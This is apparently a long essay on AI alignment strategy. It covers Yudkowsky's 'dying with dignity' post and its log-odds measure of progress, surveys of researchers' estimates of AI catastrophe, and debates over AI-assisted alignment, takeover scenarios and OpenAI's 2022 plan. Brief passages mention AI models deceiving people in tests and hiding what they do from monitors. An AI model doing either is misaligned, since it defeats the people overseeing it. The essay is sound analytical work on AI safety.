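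Not everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5 percent. In a survey Bensinger ran a year earlier, five of its researchers put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent, so three of the five gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance. Bensinger warned that five replies might not be typical. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk or ruled out becoming more optimistic, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. Researchers could choose their own direction without permission from Yudkowsky or Soares.

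The post expressed Yudkowsky's outlook, which Soares and some other leaders largely shared, but it didn't set a policy for MIRI. Bensinger was puzzled by the idea that it could, since neither a low estimate of the chance of survival nor a way of staying motivated is a strategy.

### Measuring dignity in log odds

Yudkowsky gave dignity a technical definition, which is the part of the post that works as a rule. He measured it by humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log odds are

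L = log₂[p / (1 − p)]

L is in bits because the logarithm is base 2, and each extra bit doubles the odds. At a 50 percent chance of survival, the odds are 1 to 1 and L is 0. At 1 percent, the odds are 1 to 99 and L is about −6.6.

| Chance of survival | Odds before | Odds after | Gain in bits | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 1 to 999 | 1 to 499 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 49 | 1.01 | 1 |
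| 50% to 67% | 1 to 1 | about 2 to 1 | 1.02 | 17 |
| 98% to 99% | 49 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 1.01 | 1 |

Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 percent earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50 to 67 percent, although the second change adds 17 times as much probability. Yudkowsky joked that a project could earn a bit by doubling the chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". A chance of exactly zero has no log odds, so the joke only makes sense if the zeros are very small numbers that he rounded down.

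These changes count as equal because improvements can build on one another. Suppose the chance of survival is 1 percent and seven projects each add one bit. The chance rises to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39 and finally 56 percent. The last project adds 17 percentage points and the first adds one, but reversing their order would swap those gains, so judging the first project by its one point would underrate it. Yudkowsky agreed that enough bits would mean people survived, but he told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected a handful of projects to contribute a few bits while other news made the situation look worse.

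A commenter pointed out that maximising average log odds can lead to bad choices. Suppose one plan is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1 percent or a 1 percent chance, and another leaves it with a 0.5 percent chance. The first plan is better, because its overall chance is 0.55 percent. But averaging the log odds of its two outcomes gives it the same score as a plan with a 0.32 percent chance.

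Yudkowsky answered by comparing the situation to betting. A gambler who expects many more chances to bet should stake only part of their money each time. One who repeatedly stakes everything on a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling it has about one chance in 840 of having any money left after ten rounds. Yudkowsky wrote that in the short term people should look for gains in log odds that can add up, but "Long-term, you play for absolute probabilities." His aim was still survival, and he used log odds to measure progress while survival remained unlikely.

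He also used ordinary probability to decide how hard to work. He had worked hardest when he thought humanity's chances were around 50 percent, because a given improvement mattered most then, and he had partly burned himself out doing so. By 2022 he was trying a little less hard, but he called it ridiculous to suggest that dignity meant accepting death and giving up, since that wouldn't raise anyone's chance of survival.

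### Why he would not assume that a plan works

The second question comes from a reader with a clever scheme for saving the world. The reader wants to act as if the scheme will work, despite strong arguments that it will fail. The reader reasons that if those arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so all the value lies in the worlds where the scheme works.

Yudkowsky thinks this misjudges how people would survive. As in the 2021 discussions, he puts his hope in being ready for a miracle rather than betting on a particular one. Being ready might involve following Bensinger's advice to build teams that are very good at running machine-learning experiments before anyone knows which experiment will matter.

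People also tend to make more than one such assumption. Each time they learn something discouraging, they can say that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, it has about a 0.03 percent chance of working. Yudkowsky wrote that if there were ever a good argument for staking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

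Finally, he thinks plans for aligning AGI do much worse in practice than in theory, as in rocket design or computer security. He would give perhaps a 50 percent chance to a scheme that seemed certain to work even to him, and no chance to one that seemed 40 percent likely to work. He offers no data for these discounts, and they aren't part of the log-odds measure. Someone could accept the measure and still give the second scheme a 10 percent chance.

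### Desperate and dishonest acts

Yudkowsky argues that people who believe the world is ending have less reason to break their ethics, not more, because there is no point in breaking them for something that won't save the world. His example is robbing a bank to give money to the poor. A person who thinks the consequences justify the robbery has counted the help to the poor but left out the chance of getting caught, the harm to other people and what happens to a society where people rob banks for good causes. Yudkowsky advises anyone who doesn't naturally notice such effects to stop reasoning about expected consequences and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

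He applies the same reasoning to lying about how much hope there is. A lie might keep people calm or bring in money, but if an opportunity did appear, the liars would need others to believe them and act quickly. He also advises against panicking in public, because it would associate belief in the danger with people who can't control their emotions.

One commenter suggested extreme measures to gain time, including halting the supply chains for computer chips. Yudkowsky asked how likely the measures were to work, and how likely the world was to survive if they gained it three or six more years. He objected that the plan was to do "the bad thing" and then almost certainly die anyway. The commenter then asked about enhancing human intelligence. Yudkowsky doubted there was time for that either, but favoured starting because it seemed "a bit more dignified". So he could support a plan he expected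 to fail if it was honest and did little harm.

### What the rule implies for AI-assisted alignment

AI-assisted alignment could be another such long shot. Log odds rise whenever the probability of survival rises, so the rule favours whichever of two plans has the higher chance, however low both are. Someone who is nearly certain AI help will fail still has a reason to support it if it raises the chance of survival from 1 to 1.1 percent.

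Low odds can even make a risky plan look better. Let q be the probability that the AI helpers' work is safe and sound, g the chance of survival if it is, and b the chance if it isn't. With AI help, the overall chance of survival is

p′ = q × g + (1 − q) × b

As an invented example, suppose a pessimist puts survival at 1 percent without AI help, and thinks good helpers would raise this to 20 percent while bad ones would halve it to 0.5 percent. The plan then improves the chance of survival if q, the chance that the helpers are good, is more than 2.6 percent. An optimist might start at 80 percent, with good helpers raising this to 95 percent and bad ones halving it to 40 percent. In that case q has to be more than 73 percent, because the optimist has more to lose. If Yudkowsky differed from the plan's advocates only in his estimate of survival, he would have reason to favor the plan more than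 they do.

He rejects it because he thinks q is tiny. He argued in his 2021 conversations and his June 2022 list that an AI able to help enough would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its work. If that is right, q could easily be below 2.6 percent. His rejection is therefore only as strong as those technical arguments. The April post includes little of them beyond a remark that training an AI to look friendly won't make it stay friendly once its abilities extend far beyond its training.

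The rule does exclude defending the plan by arguing that humanity is doomed unless the helpers are safe, so researchers may as well assume they will be. The same argument would also excuse assuming that people can check the helpers' work and that the work will finish in time. If each of these three assumptions has an independent 30 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only 2.7 percent.

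Researchers can still work on making the AI helpers safe. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, landfish distinguishes assuming something because it is comforting from working on something that must succeed for people to survive. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right, and it is reasonable to start on one of them while the others look unlikely. Carlsmith's proposed experiments on checking AI research are an example of such work, because they would measure how often people catch mistakes.

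Under the rule, side effects can also count against AI-assisted alignment. If the helpers' research adds 0.5 bits, but work on the helpers also brings dangerous AI closer and subtracts 0.8 bits, the net loss is 0.3 bits, which would lower a 1 percent chance of survival to about 0.8 percent. How much the work speeds up dangerous AI depends on what would have happened otherwise. Alignment researchers who use a model that a company has already released probably speed up capabilities very little. A company that trains a more capable model than it otherwise would, in order to automate alignment research, may speed them up a lot.

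In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo recalls writing a document about his concerns with trying to automate alignment research and sharing it with an organisation that was interviewing him. He says that certain kinds of virtue in an organisation would make him comfortable with it doing a lot of "dual-use research", meaning work that can do harm as well as good. These virtues matter because the people who run such a project decide who gets to use its results.

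Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn about misleading safety assessments, which would also count against the plan. If the managers in Yudkowsky's story about DeepMind had such an assessment, they would find the warning they receive even easier to ignore, and the AI's research would have lowered the chance of survival.

His betting comparison also suggests that a company stakes everything at once if it hands all its alignment research to one generation of AI with no way of taking it back. It stakes much less if it uses AI for tasks where a mistake wastes a few days, and it can stop if the results are bad.

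### Christiano's agreement about the rule

Christiano wrote in a comment on the April post that he disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its words, but liked the idea of valuing actions by log odds. He thought it would help people with very different expectations discuss whether a piece of research was useful.

Christiano gave an example in which he puts the risk of doom at 20 percent and Yudkowsky puts it at 99 percent. If researchers then solve a problem that both men consider extremely important, Christiano's estimate might fall to 10 percent and Yudkowsky's to 98 percent. These improvements are similar in log odds, at 1.2 bits for Christiano and 1.0 for Yudkowsky. The two still seem to disagree about how much the research achieved, because Christiano's estimate of the risk has halved while Yudkowsky's has fallen by about a hundredth.

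Another commenter compared this to opening a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit gives about 3.3 bits (log₂ 10) whether the lock has three dials or ten, so two people can agree on how much progress they have made while disagreeing about how much is left.

Two months later, Christiano listed the log-odds advice among his points of agreement in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He added that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who assume so will probably be wrong about what makes it easy. But he rejected Yudkowsky's odds. He thought people mostly didn't know how hard alignment was, because society had put very little effort into it. He didn't think MIRI's failures were much evidence of its difficulty, because MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

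Christiano also thought Yudkowsky was too quick to dismiss research on a technique as unhelpful because it didn't solve the problem immediately, since future researchers can change the details until something works. Christiano aimed his own research at cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thought a lot of humanity's chance of survival came from easier cases. This is compatible with the rule, since someone can give an easier case a 30 percent chance without planning as though it were certain.

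Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore accepted the same rule but disagreed about how many bits AI help was worth. Their different estimates of survival can't alone explain this disagreement, because Christiano's example shows how people with such estimates could still value a piece of research about equally. Christiano expected AI to contribute usefully to alignment before it became catastrophically dangerous, and Yudkowsky didn't.

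That disagreement also affects their estimates of survival, because anyone who expects useful help from AI sees one more way for things to go well. To this extent, Yudkowsky's rejection of AI help is a reason for his pessimism rather than a result of it. But he has other reasons too. Even if he became convinced that AI helpers could do sound alignment research, he would still expect some managers to ignore its findings.

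## How other researchers received the pessimism

Many AI safety researchers took the danger seriously, but few thought survival as unlikely as Yudkowsky did. Some disputed his estimate, and some disputed his confidence in it. Others agreed that the odds might be bad but thought "dying with dignity" was a harmful way to think about them.

### What researchers estimated

In May 2021, six months before MIRI published the first of the two texts, Rob Bensinger surveyed about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, asking each for two probabilities. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and reached the rest through contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy (a large funder of AI safety work) and two university research centres (Bensinger, 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). Forty-four people answered, and none listed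 DeepMind as their employer.

The first question was how likely the future is to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity does too little technical safety research. The second question was how likely the same outcome is because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The average answers were about 30 and 40 percent, and the medians 20 and 30 percent. One person answered about 2 percent to both questions, and another answered 98 and 96 percent.

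The five answers from MIRI that Bensinger later listed average an 80 percent chance of disaster. If they were answers to the second question, as they seem to be, everyone else averaged roughly 35 percent. Bensinger had expected his peers to be more worried. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10 percent chance of disaster from unsolved technical problems. In the survey, 11 of the 19 respondents in that group (58 percent) did.

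The first question also bears on AI-assisted alignment. To explain what he meant by enough research, Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers, copied into computers, who work on safety for 200 subjective years before AGI arrives. Advocates of AI help hope for a similar effort, with AIs in place of the copied people. The respondents attributed much of the risk to the lack of such an effort, so they presumably thought it would help a lot. But one answered 20 percent to the first question and 90 percent to the second, because technical research seemed necessary but far from sufficient. Another was much more hopeful if the ten thousand built the first AGI themselves than if they handed a blueprint to a company that might ignore it.

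Estimates also depended on who answered and what they were asked. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) reports an August 2020 survey of 135 safety and governance researchers, 75 of whom replied. Their median estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI was 10 percent, although the question covered more causes than Bensinger's did. AI researchers in general were even less worried. In AI Impacts' third survey of the field, half the respondents put the risk of extinction or something similarly bad at 5 percent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the viewpoint of people who fear extinction.

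| Respondents | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers, 2020 (Clarke and colleagues) | Existential catastrophe from AI | 10% | 23% |
| Safety researchers, 2021 (Bensinger) | Disaster because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| The five at MIRI, 2021 | Apparently the same | 70% | 80% |
| AI researchers in general (AI Impacts) | Extinction or similar loss of power | at least 5% | not reported |

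Bensinger warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and many of his respondents called their estimates unstable. But even with a large error, MIRI's estimates would still be far above those of the other groups.

### DeepMind's alignment team on the June 2022 list

These numbers don't show which of Yudkowsky's arguments other researchers rejected. The best evidence is *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, in which eight team members commented anonymously on his June 2022 list, entry by entry. They published it that August and spoke only for themselves.

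The researchers agreed with many of Yudkowsky's arguments, including that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over and that training an AI towards a goal doesn't reliably give it that goal. They disagreed most with the need for a pivotal act, if that means a sudden move by a small group. They also rejected his claim that a world likely to survive would already have a plan by now. They accepted many of his other arguments as worded but thought they implied less danger than he did. They later wished they had scored agreement with the wording and agreement with the implications separately.

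Their comments on the entries that matter most for AI-assisted alignment were divided:

| Entry | Yudkowsky's claim | Comments from the team |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Building only very weak AI won't save anyone | Some agreed. Others thought narrow AI could help people cooperate |
| 7 | No act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to be pivotal | Several agreed, if the act has to be sudden and decisive. One thought there might be technical solutions that need no powerful general-purpose agent |
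| 9 | The AI that saves the world must be able to kill everyone | Some agreed, if entry 5 is true. One thought people could end the danger with narrow AI or none |
| 26 | Knowing that an AI plans to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build one that won't | Most agreed, but some thought the discovery would be extremely useful |
| 29 | People can't foresee the consequences of an AI's outputs by inspecting them | One agreed strongly. Another hoped that people could judge the AI's reasoning instead |
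| 30 | No output that people can check is strong enough to save the world | Some disagreed because checking is easier than producing, or because they rejected the idea of a pivotal act |
| 35 | Several sufficiently intelligent AIs will behave as one | One agreed for very intelligent AIs. Another disagreed if the claim covers debate |

Much of the disagreement comes from entry 5. A researcher who thinks that narrow AI can help people cooperate doesn't need an AI strong enough to stop every rival alone, so the later entries about the dangers of such an AI matter less. On entry 26, one team member thought that clear evidence of a prototype trying to kill people would "massively" change the situation, because it would alter how AI companies and governments talked about the risk. Yudkowsky had told Shah that such evidence would leave people with no remedy.

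The team listed several questions behind its members' disagreements, including whether AI would become useful for alignment before it became capable of advanced deception. About a year later, the survey's organiser thought deception was lagging a bit behind. By then AI could write tests and critiques of other models, and researchers had tried using weak models to supervise stronger ones. The organiser was also surprised by how little consequentialist planning language models did for their level of capability, but warned that the order could still change. Models have since deceived people in tests, so usefulness is no longer clearly ahead of deception.

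The team still took the risk seriously. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, Krakovna, a senior alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, personally estimates about a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI within 15 years. She bases roughly 60 percent of her view on conceptual arguments and 40 percent on observed examples.

### Christiano and Kosoy on overconfidence

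Christiano had the same mixture of agreement and disagreement, but he also objected to how Yudkowsky argued. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he granted that AI might remove people from power in an abrupt coup, and he doubted that humanity would rise to the challenge. He had been evenly split on this in 2019, but the response to COVID made him less confident. Still, he thought Yudkowsky's claims were much stronger than his arguments justified.

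Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people have to align the first AI able to kill everyone on the first try. But he thought Yudkowsky often slid from this to a different claim, that people can't learn much about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Researchers can produce alignment failures in small models and see which remedies work. Christiano worried that nothing forces companies to solve the problem before they build AGI. He thought this made alignment vastly harder for institutions but not so much harder as a scientific problem.

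Yudkowsky seemed to feel that the previous twenty years had borne out his intuitions about AI. If so, Christiano argued, those intuitions should help him predict events better than people who don't share them. Christiano offered to make competing forecasts on any questions Yudkowsky chose. The past predictions that Christiano considered most relevant had not gone well. Yudkowsky had expected physicists to be wrong about the Higgs boson, and real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry. Many of his other predictions concern the last stage before disaster, so nobody can check them until then. They could still be true, but his record can't justify near-certainty, so the arguments have to justify it on their own.

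Christiano's complaint that Yudkowsky dismissed research too quickly was partly about logic. An objection to one way of carrying out a project, such as training a model against an interpretability tool, doesn't show that every other way will fail. Suppose that future researchers can try ten versions of a project, each with an independent 10 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is

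1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65 percent

If ten alignment approaches all share a fatal flaw, trying more of them doesn't help. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was suitably open-minded about the ways future AIs might find to cause trouble, but much less so about the ways future researchers might find to prevent it.

This reply works better against some of Yudkowsky's objections to AI help than against others. His doubts about interpretability are partly about particular uses of it, and somebody may find a better one. But his claim that any AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous is meant to cover every version of the plan. Only an argument against the claim itself can answer it, such as the ones Ngo, Shah and Christiano offered about how much AI can do before it becomes dangerous.

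Vanessa Kosoy, one of the developers of infra-Bayesianism, reviewed Christiano's post in December 2023. She was sympathetic to the charge of overconfidence and thought the Higgs prediction badly biased. But she found that people on Christiano's side were often overconfident too, usually in the opposite direction, though Christiano less so than most. She recalled Yudkowsky's comparison with rocket design, in which something the engineers have overlooked is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to make it use less fuel. She also argued that human flourishing is a narrow target, so not knowing how AI works is a reason to worry more.

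Her point is a good answer to anyone who concludes that the risk is small because Yudkowsky is too sure of himself. But it doesn't justify a 99 percent estimate, because engineers can also find their oversights by testing, and Christiano expected alignment researchers to do the same.

Kosoy also questioned his view that AI would only gradually get better at improving itself. In his earlier model of AI progress, the growth rate of x, the level of technology, is proportional to its square. In suitable units,

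dx/dt = x², so x = 1 / (T − t)

This curve is smooth but becomes infinite at time T. Kosoy suggested that there may be two such curves, one for AI that helps with research in ordinary ways and a steeper one for AI designed to improve itself. The second starts lower and later overtakes the first. If, for example, the first is 1/(20 − t) and the second is 1/[4(12 − t)], with t in years, they cross after a little over nine years. The level does not jump at that point, but growth becomes four times as fast. Researchers who had extrapolated the first curve would expect almost eleven more years of increasingly capable AI help but get less than three.

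Kosoy also had doubts about the help AI would give. Amplification requires splitting a hard argument into small pieces for people to check, which works for formal proofs. But following a complicated informal argument may require learning a new way of thinking about the subject, and she thought nobody could learn that from one small piece. Like the commenter on Carlsmith's essay, she thought AI might be more useful for capabilities research than for alignment research.

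Kosoy originally grouped Yudkowsky with researchers who hope to solve alignment through theory. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't expect theory to work any better than experiments on weak systems, and that humanity should "back off and augment intelligence" before going on.

### Whether to trust Yudkowsky's estimate

People who can't judge these arguments for themselves may adopt the estimate of whoever has thought about them longest. Ben Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, warned against doing this with Yudkowsky. He thought Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of any other clever person who had spent a lot of time on the subject. His own estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century was in the low-to-mid single digits. He supported his warning with several of Yudkowsky's earlier predictions:

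- In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010, and he thought that by default it would wipe people out.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement, with little computing power, writing an AI that would rewrite its own code and soon become overwhelmingly powerful.
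- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50 percent, on the basis of arguments that Garfinkel thought had large gaps.

Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked these examples and that a full list would look better. He also noted that Yudkowsky had disowned his work from before 2003 and didn't ask anyone to defer to him.

Of Garfinkel's examples, the 2008 prediction is the most relevant to AI-assisted alignment. If superintelligence is suddenly built in a basement, there is no earlier period in which weaker AI can help with research. AI progress has instead taken enormous amounts of computing power and data, and useful AI has arrived before superintelligence. This removes one possible reason to reject AI help, but none of the examples bears on whether people could check the AI's work.

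Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky at length the year before, defended him in the comments. He agreed that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, but called a mixed track record "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He wrote that most people who couldn't be criticised this way had never made any big claims. Ngo thought deferring to someone was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He also thought the effective altruism community's strong move towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade was better evidence than anything in the post. Garfinkel answered that an original thinker may still give unreliable probabilities, and that it matters whether the risk is 5 percent or 99 percent.

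Shah gave an example of why it matters. If AI has a 99.99 percent chance of killing everyone, work to prevent a pandemic from causing extinction makes a difference in only one world in 10,000. If the risk from AI is under 50 percent, the same work makes a difference in more than half. (The 99.99 percent was Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's view.) Ngo replied that nobody should use Yudkowsky's number as it stands. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90 percent sure of the claims behind his research, and Ngo gives them only 10 percent. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, and then give the result a weight of 30 percent:

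0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.205

A project that depends on Yudkowsky being right then looks about twice as valuable as it would on Ngo's view alone, not nine times. A funder using the same method could take Yudkowsky's objections to AI-assisted alignment seriously and still pay for some of that research.

Garfinkel later conceded that he had not properly supported his main claim, because he hadn't weighed Yudkowsky's mistakes against his contributions. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions.

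### Effects on morale

Garfinkel had decided to write publicly after the April 2022 post. He thought its large impact showed how much people deferred to Yudkowsky, since it contained few substantial arguments. He feared that exaggerated pessimism would make people anxious, put off recruits and lead funders to neglect other risks. He also saw a small chance that it would drive someone to do something very harmful.

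Some commenters on the April post found it demoralising. One wrote that they couldn't face reality without feeling terrible and were going drinking. Another knew three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it. A computer science student at MIT wrote that the post had persuaded two of a group of three friends not to work on AI. AI_WAIFU rejected the whole attitude in a popular reply, saying that making dignity the goal amounted emotionally to giving up, whatever the odds.

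The post had the opposite effect on others. One reader wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, because they realised they couldn't count on the experts to do it. Another had decided to reorganise their life. Based on occasional conversations with newcomers, a later commenter said they wouldn't be surprised if most people who entered the field in the following year did so mainly because of the post.

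All of this evidence is anecdotal. Nobody surveyed the post's readers or counted how many people joined or left the field because of it, and people with strong reactions are more likely to comment. The comments show that the post moved some people in each direction, but not which effect was larger.

Bensinger thought that people who refuse to think about losing may lose touch with reality, and that people who expect to lose may stop trying. He suggested that everyone try different attitudes and keep the one that worked for them.

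Jeffrey Ladish, the LessWrong user landfish, proposed an alternative to Yudkowsky's "dying with dignity" in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. The phrase comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a losing player's "outs" are the unlikely draws that could still win the game. A good player identifies these and plays to benefit if one comes up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's but less depressing, because "dying with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He said a leading alignment researcher had just told him that hearing Yudkowsky say all plans would fail had hurt their motivation, but he didn't know how common this effect was.

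His critics thought the comparison could encourage recklessness. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive. Someone who sees only one way out may take terrible risks for it and ruin other chances they never noticed. One commenter added that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than one that solves alignment, so the harm done by a few such people could outweigh the good done by many. Another defended the original phrase, arguing that when every plan seems to leave the chance of survival near zero, people may find it easier to tell which plan is more dignified than which is more likely to work.

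### Karnofsky's case that luck could be enough

Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was losing badly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, did not. In 2023 he argued for the possibility of "success without dignity", in which people handle AI poorly and survive anyway. He assumed that the community working on extinction risk from AI would stop growing and make no surprising discoveries. Even then, he gave humanity more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover. His story runs roughly like this:

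1. Developers train an AI of about human ability, mostly by having it predict text that people wrote and then with a smaller amount of human feedback. It learns human concepts from the text, and doing what its supervisors hope for turns out to come more naturally to it than fooling them.
2. Companies take fairly simple precautions. They train "watchdog" AIs to point out dangers in other AIs, and they attack their own models to expose bad behaviour, perhaps only because they want to avoid lawsuits.
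3. Safe AIs greatly outnumber unsafe ones. People use them for alignment research, for gathering evidence of danger and for monitoring other systems.
4. This work produces a cheap alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, or a demonstration of danger that persuades governments to enforce strict standards. Or AIs get so good at fixing security holes that people can contain even extremely capable systems.

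Steps 3 and 4 rely heavily on AI help, but luck and simple precautions first have to make the AI helpers safe. Karnofsky also asks less of those helpers than Yudkowsky did. Alignment research wouldn't have to keep up with capabilities for long, because one decisive result could be enough. Helpers that produced convincing evidence of danger might win more time without completing anything close to fifty years of research.

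Yudkowsky thought humanity was so far down the success curve that even doubling its chances would make little visible difference. Karnofsky wrote that "we aren't stuck at the bottom" of the curve and that every improvement helps. He therefore saw more value than Yudkowsky did in ordinary work such as setting standards, improving security and earning the trust of regulators. He thought most successful human ventures look like a mess from close up, including the eradication of smallpox and the avoidance of nuclear war since 1945.

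He knew of three main objections. AI might become far more capable than its supervisors before they had safe helpers. Human-level ability might bring ambitious goals with it, as Soares had argued in a dialogue with him. Or a few unsafe AIs might be able to cause a catastrophe even when safe ones greatly outnumbered them. Karnofsky considered each of these less than 50 percent likely. But if each has an independent 40 percent chance of being right, the chance that all three are wrong is only

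0.6³ = 22 percent

So someone could doubt every objection and still expect the story to fail. This is compatible with Karnofsky's claim of more than 10 percent, and he also thought there were other ways to succeed.

Karnofsky put the burden of proof on the pessimists, because an AI takeover is a fairly specific event and few specific events are certain. The best reply is that a good future is the specific event and most mistakes lead away from it, as Kosoy's point about rockets implies. Neither starting point can settle the question without evidence about the goals that training gives AIs.

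### More hope and continued worry in 2026

By early 2026 some researchers thought they had that evidence. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. He made the new estimate assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, and he was optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to monitor stronger ones.

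Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his job in AI safety a month earlier because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thought models learn to understand human values fairly well from human text, as Karnofsky had hoped. He also expected people to have many chances to fail at alignment and learn from it. AI progress had been smooth and new models were expensive, so he didn't think any single model would give its owner, or itself, a decisive advantage over everyone else. If he is right, Yudkowsky's scenario of one fatal mistake doesn't apply.

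But an AI can understand human values without acting on them. Hubinger had moved from MIRI to Anthropic, where he led a team that stress-tests alignment methods. He still worried about overseeing systems smarter than people. He valued experiments in which researchers deliberately create misaligned models, because they can then test remedies on those models repeatedly. But he thought nobody had yet seen how today's methods would cope with the crucial problem. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said that basic scalable oversight had worked better than he had expected, but that a lot "starts breaking down" once models are far more capable than people. He thought the world could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7 percent with international coordination and much more investment in safety.

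Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. He thought problems were especially likely as AI became more powerful than people, because it would then have many more ways to hide what it was doing. All these estimates are far below those of the gloomiest people at MIRI, but Dalrymple's lower figure is still a one in 20 chance of extinction.

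The hopeful and worried researchers mostly looked at the same models, but disagreed about how far good behaviour in those models would carry over to stronger ones. Leike, who led Anthropic's alignment science team at the time, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models weren't really superhuman yet. By December 2026 models had become superhuman in mathematics, but that is also the field where people can most easily check a superhuman AI's work.

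## From OpenAI's 2022 plan to MIRI's call for a halt

In August 2022, Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, wrote the company's plan, *Our approach to alignment research*, with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu. They knew of no solution to alignment that would keep working however capable AI became, and they thought one would be very hard to find. They proposed building an AI that could do alignment research faster and better than people, and gradually letting it take over more of that work.

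### OpenAI's three stages

The first stage was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI had already used it to make a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions better, called InstructGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of an ordinary model a hundred times its size. The extra training took less than 2 percent of the computation OpenAI had spent on GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions and gave some false answers. Leike and his co-authors didn't expect the method to be enough for AGI, because it depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones.

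In the second stage, AI would help people judge AI output. OpenAI had trained one model to summarise the chapters of a book, so that people could evaluate a summary of the whole book without reading it. Another model wrote criticisms of its own summaries. People who saw these criticisms found 50 percent more flaws on average, even in summaries that other people had deliberately made plausible but wrong. This is a useful gain, but a reader who finds four flaws in ten alone, for example, would still miss four with this help.

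The third stage was to have AI do the alignment research while people spent more and more of their time reviewing it. Leike and his co-authors wanted to eventually hand over almost all the thinking. They expected such an AI to be easier to align than a general-purpose AGI, since it only had to match people in the relevant fields. Language models also learn a lot about human values from text, and they didn't pursue goals of their own "out of the box". This last advantage has shrunk because companies now train models to work towards a goal for days at a time.

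In its list of the plan's limitations, OpenAI acknowledged that it had invested too little in interpretability and that using an AI assistant to evaluate other models might amplify small biases or weaknesses in the assistant. The list ended with a version of Yudkowsky's objection, that the least capable models able to help "might already be too dangerous" unless properly aligned. OpenAI said that in this case its systems wouldn't be much help with alignment, but it didn't explain how anyone would find out whether this was the case.

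### MIRI's challenge and its own lack of a plan

Yudkowsky and Soares thought the plan was wrong but were very glad that OpenAI had published it. Their colleague Bensinger reported their view on 1 December 2022 in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, which describes the plan as a variant of "use relatively unaligned AI to align AI". They were glad because writing a plan forces an organisation to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice inconsistencies and see which assumptions new evidence has overturned.

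They challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans too, leaving details vague where necessary. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. Soares guessed that various people at the companies had plans but that the companies hadn't agreed on any of them. Bensinger hadn't shown the companies a draft and hoped all of this was mistaken.

Yudkowsky and Soares were considering writing a critique of OpenAI's plan, and they challenged readers to publish their own first, so that MIRI's would be superfluous. They wanted to know whether the field could find fatal flaws without their help.

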